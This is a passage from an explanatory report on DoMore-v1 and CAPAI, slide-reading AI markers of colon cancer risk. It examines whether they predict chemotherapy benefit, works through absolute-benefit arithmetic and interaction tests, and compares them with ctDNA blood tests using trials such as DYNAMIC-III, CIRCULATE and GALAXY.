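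The larger difficulty is the small number of patients. Suppose the researchers compared 215 low-risk patients who had no chemotherapy with 215 who did, and found three-year survival of 94% and 95%, respectively. The confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3 percentage points worse with chemotherapy to 5 points better. That range includes both no benefit and the 3.6-point gain that QUASAR found in stage II over five years. Distinguishing between these possibilities will require a full cohort much larger than the interim one.

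Such results are easy to misread, as an earlier Dutch study shows. In *Benefit of adjuvant chemotherapy on recurrence free survival per consensus molecular subtype*, van de Weerd, Torang and colleagues (2025) grouped stage III tumours by gene activity and estimated the benefit of chemotherapy in each group, again without randomisation. In the CMS3 subtype, the hazard ratio was 0.68 with a p-value of 0.51. The best estimate was therefore a rate about a third lower with chemotherapy, but if chemotherapy had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. The data could not settle whether chemotherapy helps these patients, so it would be a mistake to read the result as "no benefit".

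The intervention study was still in preparation in October 2025. The researchers planned to combine CAPAI with other markers, such as tumour DNA in the blood. Bakker told oncologie.nu that the aim was to validate CAPAI prospectively. If the study left out chemotherapy for every low-risk patient, it would give a more reliable survival figure than the interim analysis, because the result would not depend on who declined treatment. Measuring the benefit of chemotherapy would still require a comparison group, ideally a randomised one.

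## Does the marker show who benefits from chemotherapy, or only who is at risk?

The published studies show who is at risk. None has established that chemotherapy removes a larger share of the risk in one of the marker's groups than in another. The marker could still guide treatment, because a patient with very little risk has very little to gain from any drug. But any estimate of that gain has to assume what share of the risk chemotherapy removes in each group, which nobody has properly tested for this marker.

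### From risk to benefit

How much a patient gains from chemotherapy depends on their risk of dying of the cancer without it, r, and the share of that risk that chemotherapy removes, k.

absolute benefit = r × k

number needed to treat = 1 / (r × k)

The number needed to treat is how many patients must have chemotherapy to prevent one death.

If k is the same for everyone, patients at higher risk gain more percentage points because r is larger, so a marker that measures r is enough to inform the decision. A marker can also inform the decision if k differs between its groups, but researchers then have to measure k in each group by comparing patients who had chemotherapy with patients who did not.

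Suppose one group has a 10% risk without chemotherapy and another has a 40% risk. If k is 25% in both, chemotherapy saves 2.5 patients per 100 in the first group and 10 in the second. If k is 60% in the first group and 5% in the second, it saves 6 and 2, so the low-risk patients benefit more. Survival without treatment is the same in both cases, so a study of untreated patients, however large, could not show which case is true.

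### How much would each risk group gain?

Here, r is the risk of dying of the cancer within three years. Its value for each CAPAI group comes from the survival figures that Bakker and colleagues reported for Dutch patients without chemotherapy. Skrede and colleagues assumed a k of 20%, and the table also shows the result for 40%.

| CAPAI group | Risk without chemotherapy | Gain if k is 20% | Treated per death prevented | Gain if k is 40% | Treated per death prevented |
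|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.3% | 1.3 points | 79 | 2.5 points | 40 |
| Intermediate | 12.5% | 2.5 points | 40 | 5.0 points | 20 |
| High | 39.6% | 7.9 points | 13 | 15.8 points | 6 |

Doubling k doubles every gain, which can change the decision. A patient in the low-risk group who would accept chemotherapy only for a gain of at least 2 percentage points would decline it if k is 20% and accept it if k is 40%.

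Both 20% and 40% are plausible. In QUASAR, fluorouracil and folinic acid lowered the risk of death from any cause by 18%, and they lowered the risk of recurrence by more. *Intra-tumoural stromal morphometry predicts disease recurrence but not response to 5-fluorouracil* (Hutchins, Treanor and colleagues, 2017) reports that chemotherapy cut recurrences among 1,800 QUASAR patients by 36% over two years and by 29% over ten. The European guideline's figures for stage III imply that chemotherapy with oxaliplatin saves about 17 of the 45 patients in every 100 who would otherwise die, or 38%. Four in five of the Dutch patients had stage III disease, for which oxaliplatin is now standard, so 40% may be more accurate for them than 20%.

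The risk estimates are uncertain too, with a confidence interval of 2.9% to 9.5% for the low-risk group. Doctors would have to treat about 170 patients to prevent one death if the risk is 2.9% and k is 20%, but 26 if the risk is 9.5% and k is 40%. The three-year limit also makes the gains look smaller than they are.

The multiplication is a slight simplification. Trials usually report a hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time. The risk with treatment is then 1 − (1 − r)^h, where r is the risk without treatment and h is the hazard ratio. With h at 0.8, the gain falls from 7.9 to 6.4 percentage points in the high-risk group and hardly changes in the low-risk group.

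Low-risk patients face the same harm from chemotherapy as high-risk patients. Skrede and colleagues estimate that 20% of patients have significant side effects and 0.5–1% die of the treatment. If doctors had to treat 79 low-risk patients to prevent one death from cancer, about 16 of them would have significant side effects. At a 1% death rate, the drugs would also cause 0.8 deaths, almost cancelling the gain. At the rate in the IDEA trials, about 0.2%, they would cause 0.16. The case for sparing low-risk patients chemotherapy therefore depends heavily on how often it kills patients in ordinary hospitals, and the developers' estimate is higher than the rate in the trials.

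### Testing whether the drugs work better in one group

To find out whether k differs between groups, statisticians test for an interaction between treatment and marker. The usual model gives each patient's death rate at time t as

rate(t) = baseline(t) × exp(aT + bM + cTM)

T is 1 for patients who had chemotherapy and 0 for the others. M is 1 for high-risk patients and 0 for low-risk patients. The hazard ratio for chemotherapy is exp(a) in the low-risk group and exp(a + c) in the high-risk group, so exp(c) is the high-risk hazard ratio divided by the low-risk one. If c is zero, chemotherapy lowers the death rate by the same proportion in both groups, and the marker is only prognostic. If c differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the marker is predictive.

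For example, if chemotherapy has a hazard ratio of 0.9 in low-risk patients and 0.6 in high-risk patients, the ratio between them, exp(c), is 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67.

QUASAR 2 cannot provide this test because all its patients had capecitabine. T is 1 for everyone, so the drug's effect cannot be separated from the baseline. The trial randomised patients to receive bevacizumab or not, but that comparison would test whether the marker predicts benefit from bevacizumab, not capecitabine.

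Randomisation makes the treated and untreated patients in each group alike, apart from chance. Here the untreated patients come from the Dutch study and the treated ones from QUASAR 2. The two sets of patients come from different countries and have a different mix of cancer stages, so any difference between them could have causes other than chemotherapy.

### Does good performance with and without treatment point to a predictive marker?

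In the model above, the hazard ratio between high and low risk is exp(b) in untreated patients and exp(b + c) in treated patients. If the marker separates high from low risk equally well in both groups, c is near zero, as expected for a purely prognostic marker. Strong performance in both groups would therefore suggest that the marker is not predictive, although DoMore Diagnostics takes it on CORDIS as a sign of "potential predictive value".

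If chemotherapy worked better in high-risk patients, it would narrow the gap in risk between the two groups. With the example's hazard ratios for chemotherapy, 0.9 in low-risk patients and 0.6 in high-risk patients, a ratio of 7.9 between untreated high-risk and low-risk patients would fall to 5.3 among treated patients.

The published ratio was higher in the treated QUASAR 2 patients (10.71) than in the untreated Dutch patients (7.9). Dividing the first by the second gives 1.36, which at face value would mean that chemotherapy works less well in high-risk patients. But the confidence interval, estimated roughly from the two published ones, runs from 0.6 to 3.1, and the two groups differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. The figures therefore provide no evidence of a predictive effect in either direction.

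### The closest thing to a test, from Japan

No published study of DoMore-v1 or CAPAI appears to report a formal interaction test for chemotherapy. The closest is an analysis of GALAXY, a Japanese study that follows patients after surgery and tests their blood for circulating tumour DNA (ctDNA), a sign of remaining cancer. The analysis was reported in *Novel clinical decision support (CDS) system optimizing adjuvant chemotherapy (ACT)*. Nakamura, Kildal and colleagues (2024) applied CAPAI to 1,082 GALAXY patients with stage II or III disease and compared relapse-free survival with and without chemotherapy.

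Doctors and patients had chosen the treatment, so the researchers adjusted the comparison with a propensity score, which estimates how likely a patient was to have chemotherapy based on their recorded features. Like the balancing planned for the Dutch patients, this adjustment cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded.

| Patients | Hazard ratio for chemotherapy | 95% confidence interval |
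|---|---|---|
| High or intermediate CAPAI risk | 0.52 | 0.35–0.79 |
| Low CAPAI risk, ctDNA found | 0.36 | 0.17–0.76 |
| Low CAPAI risk, no ctDNA found | 0.85 | 0.36–2.00 |

Nakamura and colleagues concluded that chemotherapy significantly benefited the first two groups and had "no clear benefit" in the third. But a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another do not establish that the drugs' effect differs between them. The interval for the third group includes both a 64% reduction in the rate of relapse or death and a doubling of it.

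A rough comparison of the first and third rows gives a ratio of 0.61, with a confidence interval of about 0.24 to 1.6. If chemotherapy worked equally well in both groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time.

The second row also fits poorly with the idea that CAPAI predicts benefit, because these patients were low-risk by CAPAI but had the largest estimated proportional benefit of any group. If the differences are real, the blood test seems to account for them at least as much as the slide does. *HIBRID*, a study of another slide-reading model, found a similar pattern in GALAXY patients without detectable ctDNA, with a hazard ratio for chemotherapy of 0.49 in the model's high-risk group and 0.92 in its low-risk group.

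Both analyses are also open to bias because the reasons for going without chemotherapy probably differ between risk groups. Many low-risk patients have stage II disease, for which doctors often recommend no chemotherapy, so the untreated ones are fairly typical. High-risk patients who go untreated are more likely to be frail or slow to recover from surgery. This would exaggerate the benefit of chemotherapy mainly in the high-risk group, and the marker would appear to predict who benefits even if the drugs worked equally well in everyone.

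Bias of this kind can be large. In the Dutch comparison of gene-activity subtypes, van de Weerd and colleagues found hazard ratios for chemotherapy of 0.19, 0.27 and 0.19 in three of the four subtypes. These would mean that chemotherapy lowers the rate of recurrence by 73–81%, about twice the largest reduction in QUASAR. Some of the difference may come from using stronger drugs in patients with more advanced disease, but a likelier explanation for much of it is that healthier patients had chemotherapy more often.

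### The precedent of Oncotype DX

Oncotype DX Colon, another commercial test for bowel cancer, has already been evaluated in a trial with an untreated group. It measures the activity of genes in the removed tumour. Its developers set out to predict both risk and benefit with separate scores, using seven genes for recurrence and six for the effect of chemotherapy, plus five reference genes.

*Validation Study of a Quantitative Multigene Reverse Transcriptase-Polymerase Chain Reaction Assay* (Gray, Quirke and colleagues, 2011) tested both scores, with formulas fixed beforehand, on tumours from 1,436 stage II patients in QUASAR. Among patients who had surgery alone, the cancer returned within three years in 12% of those with a low-risk recurrence score, 18% of the intermediate group and 22% of the high-risk group. The score still helped predict recurrence after tumour depth and mismatch repair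 were taken into account.

Patients with higher treatment scores did not benefit more from chemotherapy (p = 0.95 for trend). The six genes in the score had seemed to predict who would benefit in earlier studies, but showed no sign of doing so in a randomised comparison.

David Kerr, an Oxford oncologist who later co-authored the 2020 study of DoMore-v1, discussed the reasons on a conference poster. Kerr (2010) pointed out that each development study had a single arm, in which patients received either surgery alone or surgery plus chemotherapy. Differences between these groups of patients could have been mistaken for differences in how well the drugs worked. He also noted that the studies had limited statistical power and might have left out the genes that matter. Comparing the untreated Dutch patients with the treated QUASAR 2 patients to show that DoMore-v1 is predictive would carry the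 same risk of mistaking differences between patients for effects of the drugs.

The recurrence score still helped show how much patients stood to gain from treatment. A second trial, NSABP C-07, randomly assigned patients with stage II or III colon cancer to fluorouracil with or without oxaliplatin. The ASCO Post's *12-Gene Recurrence Score Independently Predicts Recurrence* describes an analysis of 892 of them by Greg Yothers and colleagues. Oxaliplatin lowered the recurrence rate by a similar proportion at all scores (p = 0.48 for interaction), so the reduction in percentage points was larger for patients with high scores, whose risk was higher to begin with.

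Recurrence in C-07 also depended strongly on stage. Among patients on fluorouracil alone, five-year recurrence ranged from 9% to 18% across the score groups in stage II, and from 40% to 64% in stage IIIC, the most advanced form of stage III. A stage IIIC patient with a low score had more than twice the risk of a stage II patient with a high score. A doctor who used the score without the stage would misjudge both patients' likely benefit. The same caution applies to using DoMore-v1 alone instead of CAPAI.

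### Is an equal proportional benefit a safe assumption?

Other tissue markers tested in QUASAR mostly support the assumption. Williams, Gray, Hills and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of CD3 and CD8 T-Cell Immunohistochemistry for Prognostication and Prediction*, counted immune cells in tumours from 868 patients, with pathologists using AI to help. Tumours with few of these cells returned about twice as often as tumours with many. Chemotherapy reduced recurrence by a similar proportion in both groups.

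Williams and colleagues then combined counts from the centre and edge of the tumour into three risk groups. To prevent one recurrence, doctors would have to treat 11 high-risk, 21 intermediate-risk or 36 low-risk patients. This is an example of the first route from a trial with an untreated arm. The researchers argue that, because the proportional benefits were similar, doctors can apply the proportional benefit from QUASAR to risks measured in more recent, non-randomised patients. The table of CAPAI gains above is based on the same reasoning.

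Hutchins and colleagues tested a marker closer to DoMore-v1, since it also comes from scans of ordinary stained slides. They measured how much of each tumour was stroma, the supporting tissue around the cancer cells. The cancer returned in 31% of patients whose tumours were at least half stroma and in 22% of the others. Over two years, the period they had chosen for comparing treatment effects, the benefit of chemotherapy did not vary significantly with the amount of stroma (p = 0.22). Over ten years, they found weak evidence that the benefit rose with more stroma (p = 0.039), but one such result is unsurprising given how many tests they ran.

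A study with too few recurrences or deaths can miss a real difference in chemotherapy's benefit between marker groups. The variance of the log hazard ratio for treatment is about 4/D, where D is the number of these events. If the marker splits the events equally between two groups, the variance of the difference between the groups' log hazard ratios is about 16/D. Estimating that difference as precisely as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many events.

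The 1,800 patients in the stroma study had 437 recurrences over ten years. Even if the estimated hazard ratio for chemotherapy were the same in both halves of this group, the confidence interval for the ratio of the two hazard ratios would run from about 0.69 to 1.46. That interval would include a hazard ratio of 0.60 in one half and 0.87 in the other, a difference that would matter a lot to patients.

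Fluorouracil alone seems to help little against stage II tumours with defective mismatch repair, a known exception to equal benefit. DoMore-v1 puts a slightly larger share of these tumours than of others in its poor class, so some patients it labels high-risk may gain less from fluorouracil than their risk suggests.

Resistance to chemotherapy could have the same effect. Franken studied patients who had chemotherapy after ctDNA in their blood showed that surgery had almost certainly left some cancer behind. Relapse in this group is better evidence of how well the drugs worked than relapse in general, because the group excludes patients whom surgery had cured. Signs of active fibroblasts, cells that build supporting tissue, and mutations in the gene SMAD4 were more common in the patients who relapsed. Miniature tumours grown from these patients' cancers were also more resistant to chemotherapy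 in the laboratory. If DoMore-v1's poor class contains many such tumours, k would be lower there than average, but nobody seems to have checked this.

Equal proportional benefit is a reasonable working assumption for DoMore-v1 because it has roughly held for several other risk markers, and QUASAR offers a way to test it. Hutchins and colleagues have already scanned the QUASAR slides at 20x magnification, but half of DoMore-v1's networks need 40x scans, so the glass slides would have to be rescanned for the full marker. The 10x networks, which ranked patients as well as the full marker did in QUASAR 2, could in principle use the existing scans. Such a test would provide little evidence about stage III patients or oxaliplatin.

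### When is a risk marker enough to leave out chemotherapy?

The Oslo developers respond that a marker can spare people treatment without being predictive. *Personalizing treatment for colorectal cancer patients by combining tissue-based biomarkers and ctDNA* (2023), from Oslo University Hospital, argues that CAPAI's low-risk patients are "likely to have similar survival with and without adjuvant chemotherapy". It proposes monitoring their blood for ctDNA and treating them only if it appears.

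The argument is sound when the risk is low enough. Chemotherapy cannot prevent more cancer deaths than would occur without it, so the benefit cannot exceed r, whatever the value of k. If 1% of a group would die of the cancer without chemotherapy, treatment can save at most 1 patient in 100, and most people would probably agree that this is not worth the side effects. Researchers could establish this with a reliable figure for the risk in untreated patients, without an interaction test.

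The ceiling of 6.3% is too high to settle the matter by itself. A useful benchmark is the gain of 3.6 lives per 100 that QUASAR suggests for stage II patients without high-risk features, for whom the American guideline advises against routine chemotherapy. CAPAI's low-risk patients would gain as much only if k were 57%, well above what the trials suggest, which supports leaving out chemotherapy. But if their true risk is 9.5%, the top of the confidence interval, a k of 38% would be enough, and the combination with oxaliplatin may achieve that. The real margin is also narrower than these figures imply, because the benchmark covers five years and the Dutch risk only three.

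The reply therefore holds if the Dutch risk estimate is about right for the patients who would skip chemotherapy, and if chemotherapy does not work unusually well in them. The first condition is in doubt because the Dutch patients were not a random sample, and the second because the interaction test is missing. The answer also depends on the patient, since some would accept months of treatment for a gain of 1 percentage point and others would refuse it for 5.

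No such argument supports giving high-risk patients stronger treatment. Their benefit could be anywhere from zero to nearly 40 points. Skrede and colleagues suggest that patients in the poor class might benefit from longer chemotherapy or from adding a third drug, irinotecan, but they call this a hypothesis. Results with ctDNA, another strong risk marker, are discouraging. In the randomised DYNAMIC-III trial, patients with ctDNA after surgery did not benefit from more intensive treatment, according to Ludwig Cancer Research's *Ludwig Link* (2026).

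A randomised trial can test the decision to leave out chemotherapy without first working out k for each group. Researchers assign some patients to standard chemotherapy and use the test to decide for the rest, then check whether the second group does almost as well. The OPTIMA trial did this in breast cancer with Prosigna, a test of 50 genes. CancerNetwork's *Prosigna-Guided Adjuvant Therapy Shows Noninferiority in ER+/HER2– Breast Cancer* (2026) reports that test-guided treatment was not meaningfully worse than giving everyone chemotherapy, and that about two-thirds of patients may have no meaningful chance of benefiting from chemotherapy. The breast cancer patients still had hormone treatment, whereas a bowel cancer patient who skips chemotherapy usually has no other drug after surgery.

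In 2020, Skrede and colleagues wrote that they planned trials using DoMore-v1 to sort patients by risk and randomise them to observation, low-intensity or high-intensity treatment. Such a trial could measure the benefit of treatment in each risk group if every group included both treated and untreated patients. No results from such a trial appear to have been published by early December 2026. In other cancers, researchers have begun to test whether slide-reading models can predict treatment benefit, using randomised trials of chemotherapy for pancreatic and breast cancer.

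### Are high-risk patients "likely to benefit"?

Even in the high-risk group, chemotherapy would prevent death from the cancer within three years for only a minority of patients, so the claim in ICT&health that the marker could help find the patients "likely to benefit from chemotherapy" is wrong if taken literally. Of 100 high-risk patients, about 60 would not die of the cancer in that time even without chemotherapy. Of the other 40, chemotherapy would save about 8 if k is 20% and 16 if k is 40%, and the remaining 24 to 32 would die despite it. Between 84 and 92 would therefore have the side effects without being saved by the drugs in those three years, though some might live longer before a relapse.

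In the low-risk group, chemotherapy would save 1 to 3 patients in 100. If it works equally well in both groups, it is about six times as likely to save a high-risk patient as a low-risk one. That would be useful to know when choosing treatment, but the present evidence doesn't support a stronger reading of the headline claim.

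## How does the marker compare and combine with blood tests for tumour DNA?

DoMore-v1 assesses the removed tumour, while a blood test for circulating tumour DNA (ctDNA) checks for cancer still in the body. The blood test predicts relapse better, and researchers have tested it in randomised trials. But it misses many relapses, so several groups have tried combining it with a slide-reading model.

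### What the blood test measures

Tumours shed fragments of their DNA into the blood, where the body breaks them down. *Minimal residual disease testing in gastrointestinal cancers* (Ramaker and Strickler, 2026) reports that half of this DNA disappears within 15 minutes to two hours. Almost none of a removed tumour's DNA is therefore left in the blood after a day or two, so tumour DNA found weeks later should come from cancer cells still in the body.

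Tumour DNA is hard to find because nearly all the loose DNA in blood comes from healthy cells. For the test used in GALAXY, the Japanese study introduced earlier, the laboratory first sequences the genes in a piece of the removed tumour and picks up to 16 mutations. It then searches for those mutations in blood taken about four weeks after surgery. The result is positive if the laboratory finds at least two of them.

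This kind of test is called tumour-informed. Tumour-agnostic tests skip tumour sequencing and look for changes that are common in bowel cancer, which is usually quicker and can be cheaper. Ramaker and Strickler cite a meta-analysis in which repeated tumour-informed testing detected 88% of recurrences and repeated tumour-agnostic testing detected 59%, with similar false-positive rates. On a single blood sample, the two types performed about equally well.

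DoMore-v1 puts two identical-looking tumours in the same class even if surgery cured only one of the patients, but a blood test for circulating tumour DNA (ctDNA) may distinguish the patients. Unlike the slide, the blood result can also change during treatment. The main GALAXY analysis, *ctDNA-based molecular residual disease and survival in resectable colorectal cancer* (2024), found that 89.0% of patients whose ctDNA disappeared during chemotherapy and did not return were alive and free of disease after two years, compared with 3.3% of those whose ctDNA disappeared and then returned.

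That analysis covered 2,240 patients with stage II or III colon cancer or stage IV colorectal cancer. Patients with ctDNA after surgery relapsed or died at 11.99 times the rate of those without it. This figure is not comparable with CAPAI's hazard ratio of 10.71, because CAPAI's ratio leaves out the intermediate group and counts only deaths from the cancer, while the ctDNA ratio compares all positive patients with all negative ones.

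A fairer comparison uses both methods on the same people. For *HIBRID*, researchers in Dresden trained a slide-reading model on 1,766 German patients and tested it on 1,404 GALAXY patients with stage II to IV disease. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the study's two-year survival figures, and relapses include deaths.

| 1,404 GALAXY patients | ctDNA found | High-risk slide score |
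|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 17% | 22% |
| Hazard ratio against all other patients | 10.34 | 2.31 |
| Relapsed within two years | 78% | 42% |
| Share of all relapses in that time | 52% | 36% |

The ctDNA blood test flagged fewer patients than the Dresden slide model and found more of the relapses. DoMore-v1 might have done better than the Dresden model, but its hazard ratio in its own validation was 3.84, also far below that of the blood test.

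### What happens when doctors act on the result?

A test can predict relapse well without improving treatment. Four randomised trials of using ctDNA to guide treatment have had mixed results.

**DYNAMIC** enrolled 455 patients with stage II colon cancer in Australia and New Zealand. Doctors based treatment on the blood test for 302 of them, giving chemotherapy only if the test was positive, and on the usual risk features for the other 153. In the test-guided group, 15% had chemotherapy, compared with 28% in the standard group. After five years, 88% of the test-guided group and 87% of the standard group were alive and free of recurrence, according to *Circulating tumor DNA analysis guiding adjuvant therapy in stage II colon cancer* (2025). The confidence interval for the difference ran from 5.8 percentage points worse with the test to 8.0 points better.

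DYNAMIC is the best evidence so far that a test can safely reduce chemotherapy, but it is weaker than it looks. Most of the standard group had no chemotherapy either, so the two strategies led to the same treatment for most patients. *Circulating tumor DNA in gastrointestinal cancers* points out that the trial would have accepted a loss of up to 8.5 percentage points in recurrence-free survival, more than twice the 3.6-point gain in overall survival that QUASAR found for chemotherapy in stage II. The trial also can't show that chemotherapy helped patients with ctDNA, because all of them were supposed to have it. More patients had oxaliplatin in the test-guided group (9.5%) than in the standard group (2.7%).

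**DYNAMIC-III** studied treatment guided by circulating tumour DNA (ctDNA) in stage III colon cancer. The investigators tested patients' blood five to six weeks after surgery and randomly assigned them to standard or test-guided treatment. *Circulating tumor DNA-guided adjuvant therapy in locally advanced colon cancer* (Tie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported on 968 patients, of whom 702 had no detectable ctDNA.

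For patients without ctDNA, test-guided treatment meant milder or shorter chemotherapy. It cut the use of oxaliplatin from 88.6% to 34.8% and hospital admissions from 13.2% to 8.5%. After three years, 85.3% were alive without recurrence, compared with 88.1% on standard treatment. The investigators had set 7.5 percentage points as the largest acceptable loss. Springer Medicine's *No success for ctDNA-guided de-escalation of adjuvant treatment for colon cancer* (2025) reports an estimated loss of 2.8 points, but the confidence interval included a loss of 8. The trial therefore failed to show that the milder treatment was as good.

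About 58% of these patients had a single drug and 35% still had oxaliplatin, so only about 7% had no chemotherapy. Even a successful result would therefore have supported gentler chemotherapy but shown little about skipping it. Marco Gerlinger, an oncologist at Barts Cancer Institute in London, concluded in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to conference abstract on the DYNAMIC-III study* that a negative blood test alone is not enough to decide who can skip chemotherapy. He saw more promise in patients with up to three affected lymph nodes. For the trial's low-risk group, Springer Medicine gives three-year figures of 91.0% with milder treatment and 93.2% with standard treatment.

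Patients with ctDNA did no better on stronger treatment. After two years, 51% of those assigned to it were alive without recurrence, compared with 61% of those assigned to standard chemotherapy. About half of the patients assigned to stronger treatment had at least three months of FOLFOXIRI, which adds irinotecan to FOLFOX. Ramaker and Strickler note that FOLFOXIRI had never been shown to improve survival over standard drugs after surgery, so the result may be due more to a poor choice of treatment than to a problem with the test.

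**CIRCULATE**, run in Germany and Austria, is the only one of the four trials to compare chemotherapy with no chemotherapy in patients who had ctDNA after surgery for stage II colon cancer. It excluded tumours with defective mismatch repair. The trial needed 231 ctDNA-positive patients but had only 41 when its funding ended, because 2.9% of its 1,396 patients tested positive. Folprecht, Stasik and colleagues (2026), in *Chemotherapy for patients with circulating tumour DNA-positive, stage II colon cancer (CIRCULATE)*, reported that 61% of the 26 patients assigned to chemotherapy were alive and free of disease after three years, against 38% of the 15 assigned to observation. The hazard ratio of 0.55 suggests a large benefit, but the confidence interval, from 0.21 to 1.48, is also compatible with harm.

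The more favourable figures in the news, 77% against 38%, come from a second analysis that left out five patients who never started their chemotherapy. CancerNetwork's *Chemo Guided by ctDNA Improves Outcomes in Stage II MSS Colon Cancer* (2026) reports that three of them withdrew consent and that, in the other two, scans prompted by the positive blood test showed that the cancer had already spread. Patients under observation did not know their result, so they had no such scans, and any with hidden metastases stayed in the comparison. Leaving out the two patients therefore favours chemotherapy. The observation group also had more pT4 tumours (20% against 3.8%). *Highlights of ASCO 2026* nevertheless reports a shift in opinion towards treating stage II patients who have ctDNA.

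**ALTAIR** tested treatment at a later point, in 243 patients in Japan and Taiwan who had ctDNA but clear scans. Most had completed standard care. Half had six months of trifluridine/tipiracil, a drug for advanced bowel cancer, and half had a placebo. The median time to relapse or death was 9.3 months with the drug and 5.6 months with placebo, according to *Post-adjuvant chemotherapy in ctDNA-positive patients with resected colorectal cancer* (Bando, Watanabe and colleagues, July 2026). The difference was not statistically significant (hazard ratio 0.79, confidence interval 0.60 to 1.05). The drug seems to have delayed some relapses without preventing many. After six months, 71% of treated patients and 46% of the placebo group were free of disease, but after two years only 17% and 15% were. Severe blood-related side effects occurred in 73% of treated patients.

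No trial has yet shown that patients live longer when doctors act on a positive ctDNA result. American guidelines therefore do not recommend routine ctDNA testing to guide treatment, although many US doctors use it. The Japanese Society of Medical Oncology strongly recommends it for choosing adjuvant chemotherapy.

DoMore-v1 has no comparable evidence, because every published study applied it to patients whose treatment had been chosen without it. This matters because a marker can predict relapse well without being useful for choosing treatment. In DYNAMIC-III, 49% of ctDNA-positive patients and 87% of ctDNA-negative patients were alive without recurrence after three years, yet stronger treatment didn't help the positive patients. DoMore-v1 is a weaker predictor, so it would be optimistic to assume that using it to intensify treatment in the same way would do better.

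### Does the slide add to the blood test?

The GALAXY analysis by Nakamura and colleagues gave inconclusive estimates of the benefit of chemotherapy, but more informative figures on how CAPAI and ctDNA relate to relapse.

| CAPAI group | Patients | ctDNA found after surgery | Relapsed or died within two years if no ctDNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 537 | 10% | 7.1% |
| Intermediate risk | 302 | 15% | 11.3% |
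| High risk | 243 | 26% | 19.1% |

The two tests overlap, since patients whose tumours looked dangerous were more likely to have cancer left in the body (third column). The overlap is only partial, because CAPAI still separated patients with a negative blood test into high and low risk, with a hazard ratio of 2.96 (1.72 to 5.11) between the two groups (last column). The true difference may be larger, since doctors probably gave chemotherapy to more of the high-risk patients, which would have prevented some of their relapses.

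A negative blood test is thus less reassuring for a high-risk patient, who still has almost a one-in-five chance of relapse or death within two years. Low CAPAI risk and a negative blood test together don't rule out these outcomes either. Based on the table, roughly 98 of the 920 patients without ctDNA relapsed or died within two years, and about 34 of those 98 were in the low-risk group, so both tests missed them.

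It is unclear how much of this comes from the slide, because Nakamura and colleagues do not report results for DoMore-v1 alone or for staging alone. Results for HIBRID, whose score comes only from the slide, give reason for caution. Among patients without ctDNA, a high score was associated with about twice the rate of relapse or death (hazard ratio 2.1). After adjustment for age, sex and stage, the ratio fell to 1.08 (0.68 to 1.72), so the score seems to have added little to ordinary staging in these patients. It did add something in patients with ctDNA, where the adjusted ratio was 1.51.

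The same could be true of DoMore-v1, but there are two reasons to expect it to do better. In QUASAR 2, its hazard ratio fell only from 3.84 to 3.04 after adjustment for staging, although that analysis could not adjust for ctDNA because no patients had results. HIBRID also included stage IV patients, whose risk depends heavily on how far the disease has spread.

Researchers at the Mayo Clinic measured the slide's contribution more directly in N0147, a trial of FOLFOX-based chemotherapy in stage III colon cancer. They used QuantCRC, software that measures 15 visible features of a tumour, such as the amount of supporting tissue and the number of immune cells. CancerNetwork's *Deep Learning TME Analysis Improves Prognostic Discrimination in Stage III Colon Cancer* (2026) reports the results for 1,817 patients. The researchers started with a model based on clinical features, added ctDNA and then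 the slide features, and recorded the rise in the c-index at each step.

- For disease-free survival, ctDNA added 0.062 and the slide features a further 0.018.
- For overall survival, ctDNA added 0.044 and the slide features a further 0.022.

The slide's contribution is small. A gain of 0.018 means that the model ranks about 2 more pairs of patients in every 100 correctly. The gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, with p-values below one in a trillion, but p-values that low mostly reflect the large number of patients. Because ctDNA entered the model first, its measured contribution includes any information the two tests share. The analysis also supports the biological picture, since patients with ctDNA more often had high-grade tumours with a lot of supporting tissue, and those without it had more immune cells in the tumour.

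Immunoscore, a test that counts immune cells in the tumour, showed a different pattern from HIBRID in patients from two other studies of stage III disease. DocWire News' *New Insights From IDEA-France & HORG* reports that Immunoscore helped predict outcomes in patients without ctDNA but not in those with it. Tissue markers therefore seem to differ in whether they are more useful after a negative or a positive blood test, so DoMore-v1 needs to be tested separately.

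A Dutch study could help to show how the marker and the blood test compare and combine. In 2025, researchers from Utrecht, Oslo and DoMore Diagnostics presented an analysis of DoMore-v1 and ctDNA in stage III patients. CORDIS lists the conference abstract but no full paper. The abstract's title describes the marker as having "complementary value" to the blood test. All the patients had chemotherapy, so the study cannot show who could have gone without it.

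A tissue marker has to improve on the predictions that ctDNA already provides. In another Dutch study, *Circulating tumour DNA in patients with stage III colon cancer*, 13% of 209 patients who had chemotherapy had ctDNA after surgery, and they relapsed at 6.2 times the rate of the others. Yet 36% of the patients with ctDNA had no recurrence within three years. Chemotherapy may have cured them, or the test may have been wrong. The low-risk group in Franken's thesis, described earlier, was identified by combining ctDNA with stage and the amount of supporting tissue. *Added value of tumor–stroma ratio to postsurgery circulating tumor DNA* (Franken, Heilijgers and colleagues, 2026) has since reported on that combination. A pathologist can estimate the amount of supporting tissue on an ordinary slide without a neural network, so it would be a useful benchmark for DoMore-v1.

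### Does a slide show who needs chemotherapy after a negative blood test?

HIBRID comes closest to claiming that a slide score predicts who benefits from chemotherapy. In patients without ctDNA, the hazard ratio for chemotherapy was 0.49 (confidence interval 0.27 to 0.87) with a high score and 0.92 (0.64 to 1.31) with a low one. After two years, 84% of treated and 69% of untreated patients with high scores were alive and free of disease, compared with 88.3% and 86.7% of those with low scores. The paper's abstract says that the high-risk patients "benefit" from chemotherapy.

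The main paper reports no interaction test, but the published confidence intervals allow a rough one. The ratio between the two hazard ratios is 0.53, with a confidence interval from about 0.27 to 1.06. If chemotherapy worked equally well in both groups, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, which is suggestive but misses the usual 5% threshold. In patients with ctDNA, the hazard ratios were 0.25 for high scores and 0.20 for low scores, so the score did not indicate which of these patients would benefit more.

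A bigger problem is that doctors and patients chose the treatment. The untreated patients tended to be older and in poorer general health, and more of them had stage IV disease. Disease-free survival counts deaths from any cause, so frailty alone would make the untreated group look worse. Stage could also explain why the gap appeared mainly in high-score patients, if many of the untreated ones had cancer that had already spread. When the researchers looked at each stage separately, they found no significant difference between treated and untreated high-score patients without ctDNA, though the groups were small. They describe their study as exploratory and its results as "hypothesis-generating".

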